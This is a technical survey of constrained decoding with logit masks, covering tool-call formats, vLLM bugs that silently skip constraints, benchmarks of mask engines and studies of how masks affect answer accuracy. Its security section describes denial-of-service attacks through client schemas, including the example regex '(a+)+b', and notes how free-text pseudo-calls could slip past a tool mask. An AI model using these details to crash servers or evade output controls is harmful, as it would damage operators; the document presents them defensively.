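| Reasoning | any text, up to the marker that ends the reasoning |
| Message to the user | any text except the markers that open and close reasoning |
| Start of a tool call | the model may write the opening marker, but need not |
| Name of the tool | only get_weather |
| Arguments | only values that fit the tool's schema, in DeepSeek's own format |
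| End of the call | only the closing markers |

A "sequence" tag joins the reasoning to what follows. A "triggered" tag covers the message and the tool call, allowing free text until the model writes the opening marker and then enforcing the format of the call. Because the sequence requires the marker that ends the reasoning, the end token is blocked until the model has written that marker. This prevents the model from stopping in the middle of its reasoning, which it can do if the server lifts the mask during that phase, but it can still run out of tokens.

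Once the model has opened a call, it can't name a tool that the developer left out. But in the free part of its output, it can still write text that resembles a call, such as the name of another tool followed by arguments. If the program that reads the output runs only calls that begin with the official marker, the restriction holds. A more lenient program that tries to recover badly formatted calls could run a tool that the mask was meant to exclude.

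An agent may have hundreds of tools, each with its own schema to compile. Schemas share parts, such as an ordinary text field, so XGrammar-2 could reuse nearly half of the structures in MLC's test with 50 tools. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM all accept structural tags in a request, so their clients can describe a new output format without installing any code.

### Constraints that a server does not apply

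The most dangerous bugs for a hard control are those that leave the output looking normal. Several fixes in v0.29.0 address such bugs or similar ones.

Before this release, vLLM accepted some schemas that put both a pattern and a length limit on the same text field, even though it did not support that combination. It now rejects them. Previously, it presumably enforced only part of the schema, so a field could have matched the pattern and still been too long.

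The release also began to forward the `vllm_xargs` field from requests in Anthropic's and Cohere's formats. Before then, a processor that depended on a setting in that field would presumably have stayed off for clients using those formats, while the same request in OpenAI's format turned it on.

Two more fixes concern the end of an output. One addressed XGrammar's trouble recognizing completed outputs in batches, which matters because vLLM allows every token once an output is complete. The other applies to requests with a minimum length, which bans the end token until the text is long enough. The server now stops generating if the grammar permits only the end token before then.

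Because of bugs like these, a server can advertise structured outputs and pass simple tests but still fail to apply the constraint under a particular combination of settings.

### Denial of service through schemas and grammars

A server that accepts schemas from clients has to compile whatever they send. In 2025 and 2026, vLLM and XGrammar published security advisories about how clients could exploit this to slow or stop the server. All of them concern denial of service, not ways to get forbidden text out of the model.

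Two vulnerabilities involved caches. Engines save compiled grammars to avoid compiling the same one twice, and XGrammar set no limit on how many it kept in memory. According to its advisory (reproduced in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-389x-67px-mjg3*), a client could fill the memory by sending many small requests, each with a different schema. XGrammar's developers added a limit. vLLM published its own warning in April 2025, which OSV's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) lists with a severity of 6.5 out of 10. Outlines had a similar cache on disk, which vLLM turned on by default, according to Corgea's copy of the advisory, *vLLM denial of service via outlines unbounded cache on disk*.

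Others needed only one request. A schema that misspelled the type "string" as "stsring" caused an error in XGrammar that vLLM did not handle, according to the security company Miggo's account, *GHSA-6qc9-v4r8-22xg*. The log in the advisory itself shows that the error arose while vLLM was compiling the schema. In a May 2025 advisory, vLLM disclosed that an invalid regular expression could also crash the server (OSV, *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j*, 2025).

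The third kind of attack uses a valid expression that takes too long to compile. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and reports that vLLM passed clients' regular expressions to XGrammar and Outlines without a time limit until version 0.24.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) gives the example `(a+)+b`, which passed every check and hung the server's worker process. This expression permits the same strings as `a+b`, one or more a's followed by a b, so a check on which outputs a rule permits would not have caught it. lm-format-enforcer had the same weakness until version 0.26.0. The security tracker for the Linux distribution NixOS notes that a client could exploit the flaw without logging in.

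Updating the software fixes these particular flaws. An operator who uses masks to restrict a model can also avoid most of the risk by writing the rules in advance and refusing schemas and regular expressions from clients. A company that sells structured outputs for any schema a customer supplies can't do this.

### What an operator should test

If the model would almost always follow the format anyway, a test can pass even when the mask is missing. The operator should therefore use prompts that ask for forbidden output, confirm that the model produces it without the mask, and then run the same prompts again with the mask on. A validator separate from the mask engine should check the results.

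The same prompts then need to run under every combination of settings that the server will allow:

- with greedy decoding and with random sampling
- with speculative decoding on and off
- with reasoning on and off, including cases where the reasoning never ends
- through each request format that the server accepts, and with the optional settings left out
- alone, in mixed batches, and with more than 128 constrained requests at once
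- with a minimum length, banned words or a logit bias alongside the schema.

The operator should also send rules the engine can't support and check that the server rejects them. A rule that leaves no allowed token should produce an error. Outputs that stop at the length limit need separate handling.

Tests before launch can cover only a sample of requests, so the server's operator can also add a check that compares every sampled token with the mask for its row and stops the request if the token was forbidden. This would catch a mask that the server computed but failed to apply, but not a stale mask or a wrong grammar, so the finished output still needs validation.

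Each upgrade requires rerunning the tests. Version 0.29.0 of vLLM alone contained 594 changes, several of which altered when a mask applies.

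## Benchmarks of speed and schema coverage

Benchmarks measure how quickly a mask engine produces masks and how well it covers schemas, because an engine is of little use if it is too slow or can't enforce the schema. Engine developers publish most of these benchmarks, and their own engine usually ranks first.

### Compilation time, mask time and total delay

An engine can delay a response by compiling the rule before generation starts and by computing a mask at every step. The user notices only the total delay, which is shorter when the CPU can do more of this work while the GPU is busy.

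If a model takes 10 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 5 seconds. A mask that takes 50 microseconds per token adds at most 25 milliseconds, or 0.5%. It usually adds nothing, because the CPU can compute it while the GPU runs the model. A half-second schema compilation is much more noticeable because it delays the first token, for example from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. For a 20-token answer, compilation then takes longer than everything else combined. The server can hide part of the delay by compiling while the model reads the prompt, and it can reuse the result for later requests with the same schema.

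Batching makes mask time more important, because each constrained request needs its own mask. On one CPU thread, 128 masks of 50 microseconds take 6.4 milliseconds, which fits within a 10-millisecond step. With 256 masks, the total is 12.8 milliseconds, so the GPU has to wait. If each mask takes a millisecond, ten requests fill the step. *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, puts the time available for a mask at between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds, depending on the batch size, the number of CPU cores and the speed of the model.

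A slow mask delays every request in the batch, including those without a schema. An earlier design of vLLM also made the whole batch wait while it compiled one request's rule, but vLLM now compiles rules in the background.

### Speed in JSONSchemaBench

*JSONSchemaBench* contains 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub projects, function definitions for AI tools, Kubernetes configuration files and the Washington Post's publishing system. It compares Guidance (which uses the llguidance engine), llama.cpp, Outlines, XGrammar, and the structured outputs of OpenAI and Gemini. Guidance came first on most measures, and one of the paper's co-authors, Moskal, develops llguidance.

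The speed tests used Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU, with one request at a time. They counted only schemas that every engine could process, because an engine that handles only simple schemas would otherwise look fast. These are the median times for medium-sized GitHub schemas:

| Engine | Compilation | First token | Each later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | none | 0.20 s | 16.7 ms |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 0.54 s | 7.6 ms |
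| llama.cpp | 0.06 s | 0.30 s | 29.1 ms |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 8.38 s | 46.6 ms |

At these speeds, a 100-token answer takes about 1.9 seconds without a mask, 1.3 with Guidance, 3.2 with llama.cpp and 13 with Outlines. Guidance starts later than the unmasked model but catches up after about 37 tokens because it inserts forced text, such as field names, directly. The speed gain therefore depends on how much of the output the schema fixes.

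XGrammar could not run on the same server software, so the benchmark compared it with Guidance on slower software. XGrammar took 0.20 seconds to compile and 65.5 milliseconds per token, against 0.01 seconds and 44.2 milliseconds for Guidance. All the tests ran one request at a time, so they don't show how the engines would perform on a busy server.

### Schemas that an engine can't fully enforce

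Suppose a shop's refund schema has an "amount" field with a maximum of 100.50. An engine that doesn't support limits on decimal numbers can respond in three ways. It can reject the schema with an error, so the shop knows that the output isn't constrained. It can ignore the limit, so the model can write 5,000 in an output that otherwise looks correct, and the shop may not find out until this happens. Or it can enforce something stricter, such as whole numbers only, which blocks a legitimate refund of 99.50.

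In late 2024, only Guidance's engine supported limits on decimal numbers, according to the documentation that *JSONSchemaBench* reviewed. None of the six systems supported the keyword "not", which excludes values and appeared in 670 of the collected schemas.

The benchmark measured coverage in two ways. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the model then produces a valid object. The tests of open-source engines used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and generated one output per schema. In this table, the first number in each pair is declared coverage and the second is empirical coverage:

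| Engine | Function descriptions | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% / 90% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 77% / 57% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 72% / 29% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |
| Gemini | 86% / 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

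The gap between the two numbers doesn't always mean that an engine let invalid output through. Outlines lost most of its points to a 40-second time limit, because some lists and sets of permitted values took it up to ten minutes to process. OpenAI rejected most of the GitHub schemas but produced valid output for nearly all that it accepted. For a hard control, that is better than accepting a schema and enforcing only part of it. (OpenAI and Gemini also ran their own models, so their empirical scores aren't directly comparable with the others.)

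A high empirical score is weak evidence of a hard control, because the benchmark counts a schema as covered even if the engine doesn't enforce a limit and the model's output happens to meet it. The model succeeded on 38% of the medium GitHub schemas without any mask.

The benchmark's other coverage test avoids this problem by giving prepared valid and invalid objects directly to the four open-source engines. Its 43 categories each cover one feature of the schema language. Guidance let invalid objects through in 1 category, the fewest of the four, and XGrammar in 38, the most. But XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. An operator who looked only at the number of accepted schemas would choose XGrammar, although it was much more likely to leave a rule unenforced.

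*JSONSchemaBench* also tested accuracy on three reasoning tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B writing its reasoning in one field and its answer in another. On school-level maths problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% without a mask to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. The gains on the other two tasks ranged from zero to 3.3 percentage points. These results cover only one small model and three tasks, and other experiments have found drops in accuracy.

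The rankings are now mostly of historical interest because the open-source versions tested date from November and December 2024. According to Moskal and colleagues, OpenAI had switched its structured outputs to llguidance by May 2025, so the OpenAI row describes a system the company has since replaced. XGrammar has also changed its parser.

### Mask times in newer tests

Moskal and colleagues report that llguidance takes about 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds to start. They measured this on MaskBench, which adds valid and invalid example objects to the schemas in JSONSchemaBench. They found other engines 10 to 1,000 times slower per mask, partly because of a few difficult schemas. IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description* repeats the 50-microsecond figure for a newer version, but the figure comes from the package's own description, not a separate measurement.

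Other teams have since timed llguidance against their own methods. Li and colleagues compared it with parser stack classification, which prepares every possible mask in advance. MLC compared it with XGrammar-2. The table gives the average time per mask in microseconds:

| Rule | Measured by | llguidance | XGrammar | Stack classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON schemas | Moskal and colleagues | about 50 | – | – |
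| JSON schemas | Li and colleagues | 73 | 26,258 | 2.3 |
| Java | Li and colleagues | 1,352 | 309,514 | 2.4 |
| JSON schemas | MLC | – | 126 | – |
| Tool calls in Llama's format | MLC | over 1,000 | 13 | – |

The 73 microseconds reported by Li and colleagues is the nearest thing to an independent check of llguidance's claim of 50, since they had no reason to favor a competitor. The two figures are close, but the claim holds only for JSON schemas. llguidance took more than 18 times as long to compute masks for Java, and MLC also found it much slower on tool calls.

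The two teams' results for XGrammar on JSON schemas differ by a factor of about 200. Both teams used versions with an Earley parser, so the parser doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues first converted the schemas into general grammars, while XGrammar has special handling for them. An operator would have to time the engine on their own rules.

Stack classification achieves its largest speed-up, up to 700 times, over llguidance on programming languages. The speed-up would make no visible difference for one request on a model that takes 10 milliseconds per token, because even llguidance's 1.35-millisecond mask is ready before the model finishes its step. For 128 Java requests on a single thread, llguidance would need 173 milliseconds per step and stack classification 0.3. When Li and colleagues ran both methods in vLLM with batches of 1 to 256, stack classification's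 advantage likewise grew with batch size. The advantage shrank with a larger model, and stack classification ran nearly as fast as unconstrained generation.

Preparing the masks takes much longer, however. It took an average of 28 seconds per JSON schema with Llama 3's vocabulary, about 8 minutes for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. At 70 microseconds saved per token, the model has to generate about 400,000 tokens with the same JSON schema to make up for the preparation time, assuming the GPU would otherwise have waited for every mask.

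### Compilation times for agents with many tools

Slow compilation matters most for agents, because the set of available tools, and therefore the grammar, can change with every request. MLC simulated this with 100 requests, each with a random selection from 1,908 tools. No two requests had the same grammar, so saving whole grammars didn't help. But the grammars shared many parts. With 10 tools per request, the engine could reuse 25% of the parts, and with 500 tools it could reuse 96%.

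XGrammar-2 uses three techniques to reduce the preparation:

- It computes most masks when generation first needs them, so it never prepares masks for tools that the model doesn't call. While the model reads the prompt, it can prepare a few masks that it expects to be slow.
- It gives each part of a grammar a fingerprint based on its structure, and reuses the masks of any part with the same fingerprint. If different text can follow the part in the new grammar, the engine rechecks only the tokens that this could affect.
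- It compresses repetition. If a list may hold up to a million items, a simple engine prepares separate masks for every possible number of items so far. But the same tokens are allowed after 10 items as after 500,000, so XGrammar-2 shares one set of masks and keeps a count, which it consults for tokens that might break the limit.

MLC added these techniques one at a time and measured the effect on the schemas in JSONSchemaBench:

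| Version | Preparation | Each mask |
|---|---|---|
| All masks prepared in advance | 4,960 ms | 46 µs |
| Masks computed when needed | 612 ms | 722 µs |
| Shared parts reused | 535 ms | 334 µs |
| Repetition compressed | 5.37 ms | 126 µs |

The last step is the hundredfold reduction MLC highlights in its announcement. It comes mainly from a minority of schemas with large repetition limits, so a schema without them would gain much less. The finished version also takes almost three times as long per mask as the first. This is a good trade for a single request, which would have to generate about 61,000 tokens before the slower masks used up the time saved in preparation. But 128 masks at 126 microseconds each take 16 milliseconds on one thread, longer than the 10-millisecond step.

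The announcement also reports compilation up to 80 times faster than with the original XGrammar in tests with 10 to 500 tools. The original was especially slow with large, changing sets of tools. MLC claims a speed-up of more than 6 times over earlier engines in general.

In tests on the SGLang server, requests finished about seven times faster with XGrammar-2 than with XGrammar, and at most 6% slower than without a mask. With Llama-3.1-8B, output rose only from 83 to 96 tokens per second when handling one request at a time, but from 738 to 1,938 with 128 requests at once. In this setup, llguidance returned empty outputs with one model and made another drift out of English, possibly because of a fault in how SGLang used the engine.

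### Comparing masks token by token

The most recent coverage figures come from Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*. Picard works for .txt, which sells the dotjson engine. He compared dotjson with llguidance 1.6.1 and XGrammar 0.1.32 on 5,047 schemas from JSONSchemaBench, without using a language model.

The test goes through a valid object one token at a time and compares the three masks at each position. If the engines disagree about a token, an engine that allowed it completes the output, and a separate validator checks the result. For example, suppose a field must contain a date, the text so far is "2026", and one engine allows a slash next. If that engine then produces "2026/05/26", the validator rejects it because dates need hyphens, and the test counts the slash as wrongly allowed. If the finished output is valid, the engines that blocked the token were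 wrong.

| Engine | Schemas it failed to compile | Invalid tokens allowed | Valid tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

The totals exaggerate how often the engines go wrong. One mistake can count as an error for every token in the vocabulary, so 23 positions could in principle account for all of XGrammar's 3.4 million. Picard also left out millions of disagreements he judged to be deliberate design choices, including 3.4 million for dotjson. The method can't detect an error that all three engines share, so a score of zero doesn't prove that dotjson is exact.

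The difference between llguidance and XGrammar is more convincing, because .txt competes with both. Most of llguidance's errors block valid tokens, while most of XGrammar's allow invalid ones. *JSONSchemaBench* found the same contrast in what older versions let through. Picard notes that XGrammar compiles some schemas without enforcing all of their constraints, which explains part of its low number of failures. An operator who needs a hard control should therefore prefer an engine that refuses unsupported schemas, and rewrite those schemas so that the engine can enforce them.

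### Tool calls with and without masks

MLC also measured how often models made correct tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common benchmark. XGrammar-2 raised the share of correct calls from 33% to 78% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 59% to 81% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 46% to 86% for Llama-3.1-70B. Whenever a model made a call under the mask, its arguments fitted the schema.

These gains are large partly because the models did badly without masks. The 70B model produced valid arguments only 52% of the time, compared with 67% for the 8B model, which suggests that the prompt or the required format put the larger model at a disadvantage. Newer models that rarely break the format have less to gain.

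Picard found smaller effects on another part of the same benchmark. Qwen3-14B scored 78.2% without a mask, 80.2% with dotjson, 75.8% with XGrammar and 75.3% with llguidance. He attributes the two losses to the engines blocking valid tokens. This is plausible, but the differences are a few points on one model, and Picard warns that such accuracy tests are noisy.

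## Controlled experiments on answer quality

Masks are well suited to tool calls, because a call in the wrong format fails. Their effect is less clear on maths problems and logic puzzles, where the format has nothing to do with the answer. Since 2024, researchers have reported effects ranging from losses of more than 40 points to gains of more than 80.

The inequality proved earlier shows that an exact mask never makes an allowed output less likely. If accuracy falls, either the rule excluded answers that the grader would have accepted, or something else changed along with the mask, such as the prompt or the sampling.

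### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues started the argument with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). They found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to reason in a structured format such as JSON rather than in ordinary text. The affected tasks included school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and last-letter concatenation, in which the model joins the last letters of several names. As a remedy, they tried having one model answer in plain text and a second convert the answer to the required format.

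The company .txt, which makes dotjson, replied the same year in a post called *Say What You Mean*. It objected that the constrained and unconstrained runs had used different prompts, so the difference in scores could not be attributed to the mask. The company has a commercial interest, but later experiments show that the objection was serious.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treated the loss as real and attributed it to how much reasoning a grammar permits. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can work out more in a long answer than in a short one. If a grammar permits only a finite set of outputs and no reasoning, the model can solve only a narrow class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those that take a fixed number of parallel steps. This fits the inequality, because such a grammar excludes every answer that works through the problem first.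 CRANE lets the model reason in free text and applies the grammar only between double angle brackets, though nothing except the prompt makes the model put its final answer there.

### What the prompt costs and what the mask costs

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the same questions in free text, with prompts that asked for a format, and with those prompts plus a mask that enforced it. The questions came from competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each model answered each question once per setting, at temperature 1 and with no top-p filter. A correct answer counted even if its format was wrong.

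| Setting | Output in the right format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format cost 4.2 points, and enforcing it cost another 1.6. Adding worked examples or a description of the grammar to the prompt did not close the gap. Lee and colleagues also ran significance tests on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 that showed a loss, 36 already showed it before the mask, and only 3 showed it with the mask alone. (Compliance stopped short of 100% under the mask probably because some outputs ran into the limit of 8,192 tokens.)

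Shorter reasoning may explain why the prompt lowered accuracy. In 71% of cases, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask.

The mask was a clear improvement for a program that can read only the right format. If correct answers are as common in well-formatted outputs as in the others, about 32% of outputs were both correct and usable without the mask, and about 51% with it.

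The 1.6-point loss does not contradict the inequality, because the scoring accepted badly formatted answers that the mask excluded. The grammars also excluded some good answers. The XML grammar allowed no "<" or ">" inside the reasoning or the answer, so a model could not write "x < 3" in a maths solution. On maths in XML, five of the six models lost a further 4 to 8 points under the mask. Some models lost as much in JSON, so the missing symbols can't be the whole explanation. JSON carries a different risk of error, because every backslash in the text must be doubled and typeset maths contains many of them.

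The grading method can also create an apparent loss. Lee and colleagues first scored the maths problems with a program that extracted each answer from the text, and formatting appeared to lower the score by 10.1 points. Many of the answers the program failed to extract were correct. When a language model judged the answers instead, the drop was 6.6 points.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blame the mask instead of the prompt. They tested six open-weight models on MATH-500, the set of competition problems that Lee and colleagues also used. The second and third columns below are both for outputs from a prompt that asked for JSON, without a mask. The second counts every correct answer, and the third only those in valid JSON.

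| Model size | Plain prompt | JSON requested, any format counts | JSON requested, only valid JSON counts | JSON enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Reddy and colleagues compare the masked score with the score that accepts any format, and find that the mask costs 9 to 28 points. But if only valid JSON counts, the mask costs almost nothing. It gains up to 3.4 points, and its one loss, of 0.4 points, amounts to 2 problems out of 500. (This comparison assumes that both sets of unmasked scores came from the same prompt.)

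The mask therefore removed correct answers in broken JSON without producing more correct answers in valid JSON. A person, or a program that can extract the answer from messy text, would do much better without the mask, while a program that accepts only valid JSON would do no worse with it.

Lee and colleagues also accepted answers in any format, yet they found that the mask reduced answer quality far less. The two studies used different prompts and schemas, and the second used an older generation of models. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

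Masks help most when a model rarely produces the required format without them. Reddy and colleagues also had models translate statements into formal logic. At most 1% of the results were valid and correct with prompts alone, compared with 15% to 23% with a mask.

A mask can also conflict with its prompt. In another of their tests, the model had to write an algebraic expression. The published prompt specifies START and END markers around the expression, but the published grammar requires double angle brackets. Four of the six models scored lower with the mask than with the prompt alone. If the masked runs used the published prompt, the mask blocked the format that the prompt specified. If they used a different prompt, the masked and unmasked runs differed in both prompt and mask.

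### Holding the prompt and format fixed

*Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (October 2026), pairs every masked run with an unmasked run with the same prompt and expected format. Ten open-weight models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters solved the problems, and an eleventh, with 32 billion, converted their answers in the two-step runs. On GSM8K and two versions of the last-letter task, every model did at least as well with masking as without it.

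The largest gains are weak evidence of better reasoning. Gemma2-9B's GSM8K score in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% with masking because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs parsed. The scoring rejected JSON inside a code fence, the rows of backticks that mark code in a chat reply, although many programs would strip the fence. *Harmful or Beneficial?* defends this rule by arguing that a schema should permit every format its user would accept. By that reasoning, a user who accepts code fences should allow them in the mask.

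The runs where the model reasoned in plain text before writing a short JSON answer are more informative, because most of those outputs parsed even without a mask. On the last-letter task, a mask that enforced only the format changed the score by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. These runs used greedy decoding, so a mask could not change any output that was already valid.

Masks raised accuracy more when they also encoded something about the answer. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, adding a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. Given "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". Under the four-letter rule, it answered "oyaa". On GSM8K, a rule that permits only whole numbers turned "28.00" into "28", the form the grader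 required. A few lines of code could have made some of these corrections afterwards, but they could not have restored the missing letter from "oya" alone.

The small accuracy gains in *JSONSchemaBench* point the same way. *Harmful or Beneficial?* also contains its own proof of the inequality.

### Valid objects with wrong contents

*The Constraint Tax* reports much worse results for small models. Its main experiment gave 1,000 synthetic problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. A mask for a minimal schema containing only an answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

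The 19.7% includes correct answers in invalid JSON. The table separates them:

| Task | Prompt only, any correct answer | Prompt only, correct and valid | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Who holds an object after two swaps | 29.0% | 29.0% | 16.5% |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8% | 27.2% | 33.3% |
| Joining last letters | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Arguments for a tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
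| All tasks | 19.7% | 12.0% | 11.0% |

Of the 8.7 points lost overall, 7.7 come from correct answers that a strict parser would have rejected anyway. The remaining point is within the margin of error. Two tasks could hardly show an effect, because the models got almost nothing right with or without the mask.

The mask also made failures harder for the receiving software to detect. Without it, 38.5% of outputs were invalid, so a parser could reject them and request another attempt. With it, every output was valid, but the share that were valid with a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. An operator who tracked only the share of valid outputs would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in undetected errors.

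The result on the object-swapping task is harder to explain. Nearly all the prompt-only outputs were valid, yet the share of correct answers fell from 29.0% to 16.5% with masking. This drop should not have happened if the masked runs had used the same prompt and an exact engine. A second experiment in the paper shows the same problem on a larger scale.

### The calendar test

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had to turn each of 200 meeting requests into a JSON object that named a calendar tool and gave a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Every object was valid both with and without a mask, but the share with correct contents was 91.5% with a prompt alone and 48.0% with the mask. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the masked model booked 180 minutes and got every other detail right.

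Either the mask excluded correct objects that the schema allows, or the two runs differed in some other way. Invalid formatting can't explain the drop, because the prompt-only objects all fitted the schema. With the prompt alone, the model wrote an allowed, correct object 91.5% of the time, and an exact mask cannot make those objects less likely. Chance is also a poor explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 36 to 51 points.

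The paper doesn't settle which, but it gives some clues:

- *Prompt.* The published prompt asks for JSON and gives the name of the tool, but it doesn't list the fields. The schema requires exact names such as "duration_minutes" and forbids extra fields. A small model would hardly guess all of these names correctly 200 times out of 200. The prompt-only run probably used fuller instructions than the published ones, or some software tidied the output before checking it. If the masked run lacked the same help, the prompts differed.
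- *Order of the fields.* A JSON validator accepts fields in any order, but a mask engine may insist on the order in the schema. The request gives the duration first, while the schema puts it after the title, date and start time. A mask that enforced this order would have excluded correct objects that began with the duration.
- *Whitespace.* Validators also ignore spaces and line breaks between fields, whereas an engine may forbid the ones a model usually writes. The paper doesn't state which whitespace the engine allowed.
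- *Sampling.* The paper gives no temperature. With greedy decoding in both runs, the mask could have changed an object only by forbidding one of its tokens. Correct objects fell from 183 to 96, so this must have happened in at least 87 requests.

The errors suggest a narrow cause. All 104 failures under the mask had a wrong duration, and two of them also had a wrong topic. The model made fewer topic errors with the mask than without it. If masking had weakened the model's general ability to follow the request, some errors should have appeared in names, dates and times. The duration is the only field that holds an unquoted number, so the fault may lie in how the engine handled numbers or the characters around them.

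Feeding the 183 correct prompt-only objects to the mask engine, one token at a time, would test this directly. If the engine rejected any, the first rejected token in each would show what the mask had excluded. If it accepted them all, the prompts or sampling settings must have differed.

Other evidence also suggests that the serving software mattered. *The Constraint Tax* ran the main experiment's schema on both vLLM and SGLang, so the rule was identical. The Qwen models scored about the same on each, but SmolLM2 did not. Reddy and colleagues found a milder case of the same puzzle. On GSM8K, their 14-billion-parameter model gave correct answers in valid JSON 91.1% of the time with a prompt and 86.4% with a mask.

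The calendar result is therefore only weak evidence that masking itself makes a model worse, but it is good evidence that turning on a mask can break a working system even when every output is valid. An operator can detect such a failure only by checking the contents of the objects against known answers, both with and without the mask.

### Reasoning first, then the mask

The studies disagree about what causes the loss but largely agree on the remedy, which is to let the model work out the answer in free text and apply the mask only when it writes the final object.

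Reddy and colleagues use two passes. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the JSON under a mask with both the question and the draft as input. The draft leads the model to assign more probability to the admissible tokens, so the mask has less to change. When asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 with only an answer field, a masked model wrote 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it wrote the correct answer, 14.

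Averaged over six models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 32.9% with a mask alone to 43.5% with a draft. On GSM8K, the smallest model went from 15% to 39% and the largest from 86% to 95%. Having space to reason doesn't fully explain the gain on GSM8K, because the masked baseline already had a field for reasoning steps there. Extra computation doesn't fully explain it either, since the models averaged 73% with a majority vote over 13 masked attempts per question and 78% with a single draft.

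The model that writes the JSON can be smaller than the one that writes the draft. A 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter formatter scored about 91% on GSM8K, compared with 86% for a 14-billion-parameter model with logit masking.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-call method, in which the model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention a format, then reformats its answer in a second call. Compared with formatting in a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. The scratchpad did not help with writing tasks. Models that wrote essays directly in LaTeX lost 5 to 16 points in quality without a scratchpad and 7 to 19 with one. The two-call method recovered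 much of the loss for most models.

A single call can also combine free reasoning with a mask. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, call their version In-Writing:

1. The model writes without a mask until it picks a trigger token, such as the end token or an opening brace.
2. The software discards the trigger and turns on the mask.
3. The model writes the final JSON object, with its own reasoning still in view.

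The choice of trigger matters. An opening brace can appear in the middle of the reasoning, for instance in a mathematical set, and the mask would then cut the reasoning short. Using only the end token avoids this, because the model picks it when it has nothing more to write. The table gives accuracy for two older open-weight models:

| Task and model | Free text | JSON mask from the start | Free text, then a second model | In-Writing |
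|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3-8B | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, Gemma2-9B | 82.7% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Last letters, Llama3-8B | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Last letters, Gemma2-9B | 9.3% | 39.0% | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| Tracking swaps, Llama3-8B | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 39.2% |

The free-text scores understate reasoning quality because the grader marked an answer wrong if it lacked a set phrase such as "answer is:". The last two columns are a better comparison, since both start from free reasoning. In-Writing was slightly ahead in four rows and well ahead in the fifth, and it doesn't need a second model.

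*The Constraint Tax* found the same order in a small side experiment with four models. A schema with only an answer field gave 26.8% correct answers, one with a field for a rationale gave 36.5%, and solving the problem before packaging the answer gave 40.7%. (For the calendar task, the paper also lists a "delayed packaging" score of 91.5%. That is not separate evidence, because the method only rewrote the prompt-only objects.)

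A mask on the reasoning itself is riskier. *Harmful or Beneficial?* used one to make models begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but one model lost 6.6 points on a set of hard competition problems. People usually can't tell in advance which openings lead to the right answer, so such a mask may exclude the best ones.

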